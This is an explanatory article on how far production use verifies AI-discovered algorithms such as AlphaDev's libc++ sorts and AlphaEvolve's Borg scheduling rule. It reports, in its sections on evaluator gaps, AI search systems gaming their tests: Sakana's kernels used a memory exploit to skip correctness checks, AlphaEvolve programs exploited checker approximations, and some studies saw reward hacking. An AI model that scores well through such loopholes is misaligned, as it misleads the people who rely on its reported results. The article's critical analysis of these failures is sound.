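# Production adoption as verification of AI-discovered algorithms

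## What an adopted algorithm claims and how it comes into use

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computing task, such as putting a list of numbers in order. Since about 2022, engineers have put algorithms found by AI systems into production, meaning the software and data centres that people rely on every day. Some of these algorithms came with a journal article, and others with a company white paper or blog post. Outsiders accepted the second group largely because the code was running and nothing seemed to go wrong. Production adoption has become a kind of verification, in which people trust an algorithm because somebody with something to lose depends on it. How much trust adoption justifies is less clear, and depends on which claim about the algorithm is at issue.

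Google DeepMind built the two systems that supply most of the evidence. The earlier one, AlphaDev, searches for very short programs in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor executes. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the search as a one-player game in which each move adds one instruction to the program. The system then runs the program on test sequences and computes a reward from the correctness of the output and the program's speed or length. A neural network that learns from earlier games guides the choice of moves. AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five elements went into libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source LLVM compiler project. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that a hashing routine, which turns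 a piece of data into a short code for looking it up, went into Abseil, another open-source C++ library.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses large language models to propose changes to programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, the program that scores each candidate. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that follows. The system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and a model returns an edit that lists passages of code to find and their replacements. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its score. The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many candidates and a stronger one to produce occasional better ideas. Tests can come in stages of rising difficulty to eliminate weak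 candidates early, and the team considered it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Inside Google, the system has produced, among other things, a rule for assigning jobs to data-centre machines and a faster way to split up a matrix multiplication in Gemini's training.

Both systems run the same loop: propose a program, score it, keep the better ones, propose again. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an application of AlphaEvolve to mathematics, reduces it to a generator, which varies the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides. Wrong candidates fare differently from one search to the next. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns code for computing on encrypted data with Google's own chips, only correct programs with high scores go back into the database.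 AlphaDev-S, a random-search rival that the AlphaDev team built for comparison, instead minimised

cost = correctness + α × performance,

where the correctness term counts elements still out of place, the performance term is the program's length, and α sets the exchange rate between them. With a large enough α, a short program that misplaces an element can beat a longer one that does not. The team benchmarked only the correct programs at the end, so this affected the route and not the result. In either design, the search has no evidence about a candidate beyond what the evaluator returns.

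### What people may mean when they say it works

Someone who cites an algorithm's adoption may be making any of several claims, and the evidence can be strong for one and absent for another.

- Correctness: the algorithm gives a right result on every input it is allowed to receive. A three-element sort is correct if it handles all six orders of three different numbers, and also the seven patterns in which some of them are equal.
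- A gain on the workload measured: the new code does better on the data and machines where somebody compared it with the old. AlphaDev's hashing routine is 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes.
- A gain elsewhere: the improvement carries over to other data, other processors or other programs. It often does not. When nilayvaish (2022), in *Modify std::sort*, proposed a new partitioning method for libc++'s sort, the gain was up to 50% on arithmetic types, and the change applied the method to those types alone because the conditions for the gain usually fail on others.
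- Safety of side effects: the change breaks nothing that relied on the old behaviour. After engineers at Google tried a new sort that left equal elements in a different order, fixing the "golden" tests (which compare a program's output with a saved copy) took a year, according to the slides *cppcon sort 2023* (2023). The new order was perfectly legal.
- Novelty: nobody had the algorithm before. A trick that saves one instruction in a sort is new only if no programmer had already written it down.
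- Superiority to the alternatives: no other available method does as well or better at similar cost. AlphaDev-S, given a near-optimal program to start from, matched AlphaDev on the length of the three-, four- and five-element sorts.

A claim of correctness covers every input, so one bad input disproves it, while a billion good ones only make a bad one less likely. A gain is usually an average, so it can hold even if the new code is slower in many cases. Unlike correctness, a gain has to be measured against what the same machines would have done in the same period without the change, which nobody observes directly. Side effects turn up, if at all, in other people's programs. Novelty and superiority are even harder to establish from production use, because they depend on what is in old code and on rival algorithms that nobody installed, and server monitoring covers neither.

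### When every answer is legal

Sorting and arithmetic routines must return the correct answer, and any error may corrupt whatever the program does next. For example, a sorting routine given 3, 1, 2 must return 1, 2, 3.

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, first finds the machines that can run a given job. AlphaEvolve's rule only scores those machines, and Borg uses the scores, along with other objectives, to choose among them. A poor choice wastes capacity but never puts a job on a machine that can't run it. AlphaEvolve's rule is a heuristic, meaning that it picks a good option without guaranteeing the best one. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction", which is fair for job placement but doesn't cover the code that computes the score. That code could still hurt the scheduler if it divided by zero on an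 unusual job or took a second to return.

A year in production provides different evidence for a sorting routine than for a scheduling rule. For a sorting routine, it mostly tests correctness, because real traffic contains inputs that no tester thought of. It adds little evidence about speed, since anyone with the code and a similar processor can time the routine. A scheduling rule has little to get wrong, but a year in production can support the claimed gain, though only for that company's fleet (all the machines it operates) and mix of jobs. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they don't have the machines or the jobs.

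Engineers can also prevent wrong answers by limiting what the search may change. In the Gemini work, AlphaEvolve altered only the tiling of a matrix multiplication, which is the size of the blocks that the kernel (a small routine that runs on an accelerator chip) divides the problem into. A bad block size slows the kernel but doesn't change the product. For FlashAttention, a kernel central to many language models, the search could rewrite the compiled code, so wrong answers were possible. The team compared each modification with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Hashing falls between these two cases. Mankowitz and colleagues note that a hash function's correctness depends on the number of collisions, cases in which two different inputs get the same code, so it is a matter of degree.

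### From candidate to production

Getting a better algorithm into use is separate work from finding one, and researchers have tended to neglect it. *A Long Journey of Changing std::sort Implementation at Scale* (Kutenin, 2023) observes that people have claimed better sorting algorithms for almost 50 years, while the question of adopting one at scale "is often left behind". *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) divides the work into four steps: define, measure, optimize and apply. The first three belong to the search, and nearly everything that makes adoption informative happens in the fourth.

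The search ends with an offline score, measured away from any live system. Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, asks for three tiers of tests. The first checks whether the code runs and whether it should be run, including static analysis, code quality, security review and compliance, and a candidate that fails gets a score such as −10,000. Careful teams also hold back some data. For the matrix-multiplication kernel, Google's engineers collected input shapes from real users, gave half of them to the search and tested the winner on the other half. Klarna, a payments company, says its search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, so a person will look closely at only a few of the survivors.

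Many published gains have only reached this stage. Kinaxis, a supply-chain software firm, reports accuracy improvements of more than 22% with over 90% less running time, based on benchmark datasets and results "in early testing". These offline scores are promising, but they aren't evidence of performance in production because nothing had been deployed yet.

The next step is code review, in which people other than the author read the change and decide whether they want it. In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to accept changes to the shared code base. The code they review may differ from the code the search scored. AlphaDev's output was assembly, which the team had to translate back into C++ before sending it for review. For the five-element sort, they chose a 43-instruction program over their shortest, which had 42, because it made for more efficient C++. Readability also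 matters a lot. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule to a deep reinforcement learning approach partly because the rule was a few lines of code that engineers could interpret and debug, though Novikov and colleagues say it also performed better. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says in Google's release announcement that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

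After review, the change comes into use in one of two ways. A library's maintainers can merge it into the main version of the code, and everyone downstream then receives it with the next upgrade, usually without having looked at it. Mankowitz and colleagues put libc++'s users at several million, but only a small number of people decided to adopt the change. A company that operates its own machines can instead do a staged rollout, in which it puts the change on a few machines first and then on more, and can reverse it if needed. Novikov and colleagues report rolling the scheduling rule out to Google's entire fleet, but do not describe the intermediate stages.

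Once the code is live, engineers watch for crashes, wrong output, slower responses and wasted capacity, and compare the actual gain with the gain predicted from the offline score. Live systems can expose problems that earlier tests miss. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes deploying a hardened version of libc++, which has extra safety checks, across Google. It discusses the benefits of hardening in production rather than in pre-production, and the bugs found.

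After release, engineers either keep the change or remove it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the scheduling rule had been in production for over a year, and its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the search system itself as a "core component" of the company's infrastructure. Long use is some evidence that nobody found a serious fault, but it is weaker evidence if removing the code takes effort, because code that does no visible harm tends to stay. The two announcements list what went into use, but neither mentions a candidate that scored well offline and then failed review or was withdrawn after release. Presumably there were some, and without their number, nobody outside the company can work out how often a candidate with a good offline score passes review and stays in use.

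### Journal reviewers and adopters

Journal reviewers judge whether a paper's claims follow from the evidence, whether the result is new, and how it compares with earlier work. They rarely run the code on their own systems, and they aren't responsible for checking whether it would break another project's tests. People deciding whether to adopt an algorithm ask whether it compiles on their system, whether it is correct, whether it runs faster on their data, and who will maintain it after the author moves on. The algorithm doesn't have to be new or the best available, as long as it is better than the code already in place.

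Reviewers and adopters also stand to lose different things. A reviewer who misses a mistake is usually anonymous and suffers little for it, while the authors and the journal may face a correction and some embarrassment. An adopter who is wrong gets corrupted data, an outage, or a bill for idle machines. This risk is the main reason to take adoption seriously as evidence, but it applies only to certain mistakes. Google bears the full loss if its scheduling rule wastes capacity, but loses almost nothing if its published gain is somewhat too high or the rule turns out to resemble one from an old textbook. In the AlphaEvolve cases, the same company found the algorithm, adopted it, measured the result and announced it. The customer gains in Google Cloud's release announcement are reported by the customers themselves, in a post meant to sell the product.

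An algorithm can go through both kinds of review, as AlphaDev's sorting routines did. Vaish and Mankowitz (2023) presented the work to LLVM developers in February 2023, in *A new implementation for std::sort*, and *Nature* published the AlphaDev paper that June. The scheduling rule, by contrast, ran for a year or more before Google DeepMind described it in a self-published white paper.

Some algorithms cannot be used yet, so no adopter can judge them. In November 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) announced improved circuits for quantum computers. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind could not test these circuits on ordinary computers or on today's small quantum processors. The company therefore required a mathematical proof of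 every result, which AI agents wrote in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Such a proof covers every permitted input, which production use cannot do. However, no machine yet exists on which anyone could time the circuits and confirm the savings in practice. The headline figure, an 11.8-fold reduction for a fusion research circuit, is based on a measure that combines the number of qubits (the basic units of quantum information) with the number of operations.

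## What a search program's own tests leave unchecked

A search keeps the candidates that its evaluator scores highly, so any gap between the score and what engineers want can lead it to keep the wrong ones. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026), a survey of language models that design and run computing systems, states the problem formally. Engineers want the candidate a that minimizes J(a), a measure such as running time, among the candidates that meet their requirements for correctness, security and service. The search has only the evaluator's feedback F(a), which may come from tests, a simulator or a recorded workload and stands in for both J and the requirements. A candidate can therefore score well on F and still break a requirement, or perform worse on J, once it is in use.

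Human programmers also work with incomplete tests, but they rarely try thousands of variants against one set of tests. If one candidate in a thousand exploits a fault in the tests, a search over 3,000 candidates has about a 95% chance of producing at least one that does. That candidate then gets a top score, and the search uses it as a starting point for others.

Luck also inflates the winner's score. If 6,000 candidates, about as many as Klarna's search went through, all ran at the same speed and each timing had random noise with a standard deviation of 1%, the best would look about 3.7% faster than average. Timing the winner again takes little work and removes this error, but a team that publishes the score from the search itself will overstate the gain.

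Repeated timing doesn't help with the more serious problems. The test code may have a bug, the test inputs may differ from real ones, a simulator may leave out a constraint, or the baseline (the older code the new code has to beat) may be weak. Tests also miss what reviewers judge by reading the code, and maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

### Sakana AI's GPU kernels

The best-known case of faulty test code comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese company. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presents a system that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics chips (GPUs). Language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into a working CUDA kernel. An evolutionary loop then generates variants, compares their output with PyTorch's, and times them on an NVIDIA H100 chip. Up to five correct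 kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, go into the prompt for the next round.

The team ran the system on KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 neural-network tasks. In the revised version of the paper, the kernels matched or beat plain PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and ran at least 50 times as fast for a few operations. The typical gain was smaller than the speed-ups of 10 to 100 times in the headlines.

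Sakana released the kernels along with the paper, so outsiders could run them. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested them and found that some had bypassed the evaluation. The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let a kernel avoid the correctness check, so a kernel could score as very fast without computing the right answer. The news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) was updated on 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, to add that outside analysis had failed to verify the claimed speed-ups.

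Sakana acknowledged in a public statement that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases". In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues wrote that it had worked in "a small percentage of cases". Neither phrase gives a count, so readers can't tell how many of the original results depended on the exploit. Bizety's *Cool Startup* reprints the end of the statement, in which the company apologised, promised a revision and said it had made the correctness check and timing code more robust.

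That repair covered Sakana's own evaluation code, but KernelBench had faults too, and some were already public. Earlier that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had published kernel experiments that left out KernelBench's trivial or abnormal tasks. Sakana kept all 250 tasks so that its results would be comparable with KernelBench's, and ran extra checks on its top kernels.

Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, went back over the benchmark with an improved version of the system. They recount METR's finding that about 40 tasks had problems, and these are easy to exploit once a search is running:

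- Some tasks have very small correct outputs. If the right answers are all around 0.000001 and the check allows an error of 0.00001, a kernel that returns nothing but zeros passes.
- In others, the output barely changes from one random input to the next, so a kernel can return a stored answer without computing anything.
- Some PyTorch reference programs are inefficient or do redundant work, and a kernel gains speed just by leaving that work out.
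- For very small kernels, the timing mostly measures overhead on the main processor, so the search optimises the wrong thing.

The new system's average speed-up on 200 of the tasks was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when the team excluded the contaminated tasks. Some of the faulty kernels had passed KernelBench's verification with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few of those can raise an average substantially. For example, if 197 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as the baseline and three falsely show a hundredfold gain, the mean is about 3, while the median is still 1.5.

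The follow-up's new benchmark tests each kernel from several starting states and on several input configurations. The team also added three language-model checkers, which look for compilation errors, memory faults and numerical errors before a kernel reaches the hardware test. On balanced sets of 30 kernels, their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%, where guessing would give 50%. The checkers raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% in forward passes (the computation that produces a network's output). They are a useful filter, but they can't replace running the code, since the numerical checker was wrong about a quarter of the time.

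Adoption would probably have caught the original fault quickly, since a kernel that skips the computation returns wrong numbers from its first day in use. But the fault was found because Sakana had released the code and an outsider had a reason to run it. Outsiders can't test an algorithm this way if it stays inside a company.

### When the tests are too narrow

A kernel can give correct answers on every input and still lose its speed advantage outside the tests if the search overfits it to the cases it is scored on. KernelBench scores each kernel on a single input configuration, so it can't detect this overfitting.

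Lange and colleagues optimised kernels for one input shape and then timed them on shapes the search had never used. Kernels for two simple operations, a normalisation step and a layer from a small digit-recognition network, lost speed on the unfamiliar shapes. Kernels for a more complex block from ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept their advantage. The team concluded that gains across the full range of input shapes remain difficult to achieve. An adopter therefore needs to know which shapes the developers timed and whether its own programs use similar ones.

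Evolutionary coding agents, the family of systems that includes AlphaEvolve, show the same weakness in other kinds of program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open-source frameworks with five language models. Ten of their sixteen tasks came from AtCoder programming contests, in which contestants write heuristics for hard optimisation problems. Each program has a public score, visible during the search, and a private score on test cases that nobody sees in advance. This makes the contests a good model of deployment, with the private cases standing in for real traffic.

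The team re-scored the sequence of best programs from 30 run-problem pairs on the private tests. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the problems on which the team scored them. On one problem, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though their public score had risen. The 30% is a rough figure, because 30 pairs gives perhaps seven or eight per framework. The ShinkaEvolve result is more informative, because it shows that a public score can rise while the private score falls sharply.

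The same study classified every edit the agents made. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants, but other kinds, such as changes to a program's architecture or efficiency, were more likely to raise the score. Tuning constants is an obvious way to overfit, since a threshold can fit the test cases closely without capturing anything general about the problem. The edit counts don't prove that the contest programs were overfitted in this way.

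Giving a search program more examples doesn't always help it find general solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve did better in experiments aimed at general constructions when it had less information. For example, showing it previous best solutions only for small cases seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas. Training on families of related problems also helped. These results may not transfer to a kernel or a scheduler, because they come from mathematics, where a person can often inspect a construction and see why it generalises.

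Holding back some of the data, as Google did with input shapes for its matrix-multiplication kernel, detects overfitting to particular examples. It doesn't protect against a change in the workload, because the held-back data comes from the same users in the same period. Zhou (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the systems that answer requests to language models, argues that teams usually validate heuristics on average conditions, while production brings sudden surges, linked failures and gradual drift. A rule that does well on a standard set of recorded conversations could fail badly when a popular new application sends unusual requests. Zhou proposes algorithms with proven worst-case bounds, which limit how far performance can fall below the optimum whatever the requests look like. Zhou's case rests on argument rather than measurement, and the bounds hold only for the mathematical model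 of the system, which may leave something out.

### Simulators and what they leave out

Nobody would try thousands of untested scheduling rules on a live data centre, so searches for such rules usually run in a simulator. Google, for instance, found a rule for its Borg cluster manager using a simulator that replays past workloads. A simulator includes only the overheads and limits that its developers put in. If it ignores the time needed to move a running job, a rule that moves jobs constantly will score very well in the simulator but waste hours copying data on real machines.

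Clear published examples of this failure are hard to find, perhaps because it is rare, or because teams notice the missing constraint, fix the simulator and publish only the final run. The closest documented case is again from mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve's programs exploited approximations in the checker. One approximation was in checking that a quantity stays above zero everywhere. A computer can't check infinitely many points, so the checker tests a finite set, and a function can pass even if it dips below zero between them. A simulator that samples the state of a cluster once a minute could similarly miss a violation between samples.

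Researchers at Berkeley tested this approach on several computer systems problems in their case studies of AI-driven systems research (ADRS, 2025), using OpenEvolve with simulators as the evaluators. The problems included placing models on GPUs, scheduling work on cheap machines that a cloud provider can take back at any time, and balancing load in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. According to Shen and colleagues, each case study cost at most $20 in language-model use. That figure excludes the work of building the evaluators, which the Berkeley group found difficult to design. Across the studies of this kind in the survey, evolved policies could overfit the evaluator. Several teams also reported reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole) or stalled progress that they could fix only by changing what the evolved policy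 could see and control.

Shen and colleagues also compared the gains reported in such studies by where the teams measured them. The largest gains come mostly from simulators and offline tests, and the only one measured in production is the smallest.

| Where measured | System and task | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or offline test | ADRS: load balancing in mixture-of-experts models | Balancing algorithm's own running time down from 19.6 to 3.7 milliseconds (a factor of 5.3) |
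| Simulator | Glia: routing requests to a language model | Mean completion time down by a factor of 2.2 |
| Simulator | SchedMate: scheduling deep-learning jobs | Mean completion time down by a factor of 1.23 to 1.91 |
| Real cluster | SchedMate, same task | Mean completion time down by a factor of 1.24 |
| Real cluster | OptiCo: settings for distributed training | 1.02 times the hardware utilisation of the best expert settings |
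| Real cluster | Autopoiesis: policies for serving models | 1.79 times as fast as SpotServe, an existing system |
| Four-GPU test cluster | Glia, same task | Slowdown of requests reduced by a factor of more than 4.5 |
| Production | AlphaEvolve: job placement in Borg | 0.7% of the fleet's computing capacity recovered |

Among the orchestration studies that the survey names (those on scheduling, routing and dividing up work), only AlphaEvolve's reports deployment in production.

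Shen and colleagues caution against blaming simulator optimism alone when gains shrink outside simulation, and the results in the table support them. SchedMate offers the clearest comparison because its developers measured the same system in a simulator and on a physical cluster. The simulator deviated from the cluster by less than 3.7%, and the factor of 1.24 measured on the cluster falls near the bottom of the simulated range. The simulated results vary because they cover four different recorded workloads. Glia's gain was larger on real hardware than in its simulator, although the two measurements used different metrics.

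The other rows differ in too many ways to compare. A factor of 5.3 for one small algorithm and 0.7% of everything Google runs measure different things, and the second may well save far more money. The survey has only one production result, which isn't enough to show how much a typical gain shrinks between the simulator and production.

SchedMate's result is also limited evidence about evolved algorithms, because SchedMate uses retrieval and prompting to estimate how long jobs will take, cancel bad placement decisions and diagnose failures. It doesn't breed thousands of policies and keep those with the best simulated score. An evolutionary search can push a policy into situations where the simulator was never compared with real machines, and an error of 3.7% on ordinary workloads is weak evidence of accuracy there. A team that relies on an evolved rule would need to test the simulator on that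 rule's behaviour.

### How the baseline changes the reported factor

A speed-up is the baseline's time divided by the new program's time, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the new program. Suppose a new kernel takes 10 milliseconds. It is three times as fast as a naive version that takes 30, 1.2 times as fast as a compiled version that takes 12, and slower than a specialist's version that takes 9. All three comparisons are correct, but only the last matters to an engineer who already has the specialist's version.

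On some operations, a weak baseline can make a speed-up look very large. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its main diagonal, so multiplying an n × n diagonal matrix by another matrix takes one multiplication per entry of the result. A program that treats it as a full matrix does n multiplications per entry. For n = 1,000, any competent rewrite of that program cuts the arithmetic a thousandfold without a new idea. Sakana reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for several operations, including diagonal matrix multiplication, where a speed-up of that size isn't by itself evidence of an unusual discovery.

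Sakana's paper also shows how much the choice between two reasonable baselines matters. Lange and colleagues compared their kernels with ordinary PyTorch, which runs operations one at a time, and with PyTorch's compiler, which optimises the program first. On single operations, the median speed-up was 1.13 against ordinary PyTorch and 2.53 against the compiler, which often doesn't help with such small tasks. On whole networks, the median was 1.29 against ordinary PyTorch but 0.92 against the compiler, so the typical kernel was slower than the compiled version. Reporting only the more flattering baseline at each level would hide that slowdown.

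Shen and colleagues give further examples. AwareCompiler, which uses a language model to choose compiler optimisations, shrinks programs substantially compared with the unoptimised input, but its average reduction differs by only 0.05 percentage points from that of a standard compiler setting for small code. ASAP, a system that proposes how to split a training job across chips, rediscovered the human experts' layout in all three test cases, so the speed-ups in that study come from a layout the experts had already found.

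Glia's factor of 2.2 is relative to a simple rule that sends each request to the least busy machine. The factor is 1.6 relative to a policy that OpenEvolve found with the same simulator, and Glia only matches a design that took a human expert two weeks. Matching an expert may still be very useful if the search takes hours and the expert isn't available, but the benefit is then saved time and expert effort, not a better algorithm.

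A baseline can also differ from the new version in more than the algorithm. Primus, an agent that tunes the settings of training jobs, improved measured performance by 27% over a published reference. Part of the change was a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which engineers could have made without any search. The Primus team also separated the sources of its projected gains. In this case, the quality of the scoring model mattered more than the choice of agent. Replacing a purely theoretical scoring model with one calibrated on benchmarks raised projected throughput by 36% with the same agent, while replacing a general coding agent with the specialised one added 10% with the same scoring model. With the less accurate scoring model, the agent did worse than an exhaustive search over 530 configurations, with a projected gain of 2.3% against 8.6%.

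For adoption, Shen and colleagues recommend comparing a new program with the one that would otherwise run on the same system. Anyone who replaces working code makes this comparison almost automatically, which is an advantage of adoption over a published benchmark. But the comparison doesn't measure how good the old code was. A company that replaces a neglected heuristic may see a large gain that competitors who tuned theirs years ago could not get.

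Zhou suggests using the theoretical limit as a baseline, because it doesn't depend on anyone's old code. If a scheduling rule is within 5% of the best any rule could achieve, further searching is mostly wasted effort, while a rule 50% away leaves plenty of room for improvement. Such limits exist only for problems that someone has modelled mathematically, and many of the relevant problems in a large data centre don't have one yet.

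## The AlphaDev sorting routines and their review in LLVM

AlphaDev contributed a few dozen lines of C++ to libc++. Almost everything about them is public, including how the search was scored, what the reviewers asked and the 2024 repairs, so an outsider can trace who checked what.

### Why a long sort calls short ones

libc++ sorts a long list by dividing it. It picks one element, the pivot, moves smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other, and then does the same to each side. The pieces soon become short, and when a piece has exactly three, four or five elements, the library calls a routine written for that length. Pieces of 6 to 23 elements go to insertion sort, which takes the elements one at a time and slides each into its place.

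The three-element routine also helps to choose the pivot. In LLVM's source file for the sort, the library sorts the first, middle and last elements of a piece and takes the median as the pivot. For pieces longer than 128 elements, it does this four times to get closer to the true middle. Every such split therefore calls the routine at least once, even when the list has a million elements. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run the small sorts trillions of times a day.

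Before 2022, the libc++ versions of these routines compared two elements, jumped to one of two pieces of code depending on the result, compared again, and so on. A modern processor predicts which way a jump will go before the comparison finishes, starts on that code, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. When the numbers are in random order, the prediction is often wrong. Branchless code avoids this problem by replacing the jumps with conditional moves, which copy a value only if an earlier comparison came out a certain way, so the processor executes the same instructions whatever the data.

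The branchless routines make more comparisons on average. The old three-element routine made two or three (2.67 on average if all six orders are equally likely), while the new one always makes three. For five elements, the old routine made between four and ten, and the new one always makes nine. Avoiding branches is worth the extra comparisons when a comparison takes one instruction, but not when it takes a hundred. Much of the review in LLVM was about this tradeoff.

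### What AlphaDev searched over and what it scored

AlphaDev built its programs from a subset of the instructions for x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. The main ones copy a value, compare two values, copy a value conditionally, or jump. Before each move, the system received the program so far and the contents of memory and the registers (the processor's own storage slots) after that program ran on the test inputs. Mankowitz and colleagues limited the possible moves with a few rules, such as reading memory locations in order and never making two comparisons in a row. The system then looked several moves ahead with a tree search, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

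AlphaDev scored the correctness of three-element sorting programs by testing each one on all the unsorted arrangements of three elements, so the evaluator can cover nearly every case for programs this short. Testing this thorough isn't possible for other problems, such as decoding variable-length integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing structured data. AlphaDev found a routine for this that is about three times as fast as the human benchmark, but the team scored its correctness on 80 inputs that covered common uses.

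For sorts of a fixed length, the speed score was the number of instructions, since a shorter program is usually faster when it contains no jumps. The team also searched for variable sorts, which accept any number of elements up to a limit. These need jumps, which make length a poor guide to speed, so the team scored some of the searches on measured time instead. It ran each timed program on 100 machines and took the fifth percentile of the timings, which excludes most delays from other software. Because timing is slow, part of the neural network learned to predict the measured time, so the team had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs generated.

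The table gives the instruction counts from the searches that scored programs by length. The human benchmarks for the fixed-length sorts are sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps. For the variable sorts, they are programs that pick the right network for the input's length.

| Routine | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 elements | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 elements | 28 | 28 |
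| Exactly 5 elements | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 elements | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 elements | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 elements | 63 | 115 |

AlphaDev's variable sorts improved much less in speed than in instruction count. For up to five elements, AlphaDev nearly halved the instruction count, but in a separate search that optimized for time, its best program took only 5.8% less time than the benchmark. The time savings were 3.9% for up to three elements and 5.3% for up to four.

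Only the fixed-length sorts went into libc++. The counts in the table don't predict how much libc++ gained, because the table compares AlphaDev with sorting networks, while libc++ was using routines with many jumps. When Mankowitz and colleagues rewrote their sorts in C++ and timed them in the library, they measured improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five elements and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. These figures cover two integer types and one floating-point type on three processor designs (ARMv8, Intel Skylake and AMD Zen 2). The gain for long sequences is small, presumably because a long sort spends most of its time splitting the sequence into smaller pieces, which these routines don't do.

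The paper attributes the gains to both the branchless code and a new instruction-saving trick, but doesn't say how much each contributed. For the four-element sort, AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the known network, so any gain at that length came from removing the jumps, which an engineer could have done with a textbook sorting network.

### Three numbers through the merged code

The trick, which the team calls the AlphaDev swap move, is easiest to follow in the three-element routine. Call the elements a, b and c. In the C++ code, the routine has two steps:

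```
Step 1, on b and c:
    put the smaller value in b and the larger in c

Step 2, on a, b and c, given that b ≤ c:
    t = the smaller of a and c
    c = the larger of a and c
    if t < b:   leave a and b as they are
    otherwise:  copy b into a, then copy t into b
```

The saving comes from the line that leaves a and b unchanged. After step 1, b ≤ c, so if t is smaller than b, it can't have come from c. It must be the value already in a, so the program doesn't need to write it there again. An ordinary network computes the smallest of all three elements for the first position, while the swap move computes only the smaller of a and b. This takes one fewer instruction and gives the same answer as long as b ≤ c.

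For the input (3, 2, 1), step 1 compares 2 with 1 and exchanges them, which gives (3, 1, 2). Step 2 sets t to 2, the smaller of 3 and 2, and c to 3. Since t is not smaller than b, which is 1, the routine copies 1 into a and 2 into b. The result is (1, 2, 3).

Suppose step 2 runs alone on (4, 4, 1), where b is larger than c. It sets t to 1, the smaller of 4 and 1, and c to 4. Since 1 is smaller than b, it leaves a and b unchanged. The result, (4, 4, 4), is sorted but has lost the 1, so it would pass a test that only checks whether the output is sorted. In the full routine, step 1 first turns the input into (4, 1, 4), and step 2 then correctly produces (1, 4, 4).

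An order check would miss the omission of step 1 only on inputs like (4, 4, 1), in which two equal numbers precede a smaller one. If b is larger than c and c is at least as large as a, step 2 changes nothing and the output is out of order. If c is smaller than a, the output is (a, b, a), which is in order only when a and b are equal. Any test with the input (3, 2, 1) would expose the mistake, since step 2 alone turns it into (3, 2, 3).

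The five-element routine uses step 2 three times, and each use relies on an order that earlier steps have established. Saving one instruction each time would shorten the 46-instruction benchmark to 43, the length of the program the team chose to translate for libc++. The library's four-element routine consists of five ordinary conditional swaps and does not use the swap move. Mankowitz and colleagues describe a second saving, the copy move, but it comes from an eight-element network, and libc++ has no eight-element routine.

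### From submission to merge

On 24 January 2022 Marco Gelmi, a member of the AlphaDev team, submitted the C++ code to LLVM. In the description of his submission, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (marcogelmi, 2022), he disclosed that the functions "have been generated using Reinforcement Learning". He linked to benchmark tables for Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and claimed statistically significant improvements in sorting random integers on test cases from 1 to 262,144 elements. *Nature* received the AlphaDev manuscript only on 25 July, so LLVM's reviewers had no published article to consult.

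None of the reviewers asked about the reinforcement learning. Nikolas Klauser, a libc++ developer who posts as philnik, replied within 22 minutes, mostly about coding style. He complained, for example, that `__magic_swap` was "a really bad name" for a function.

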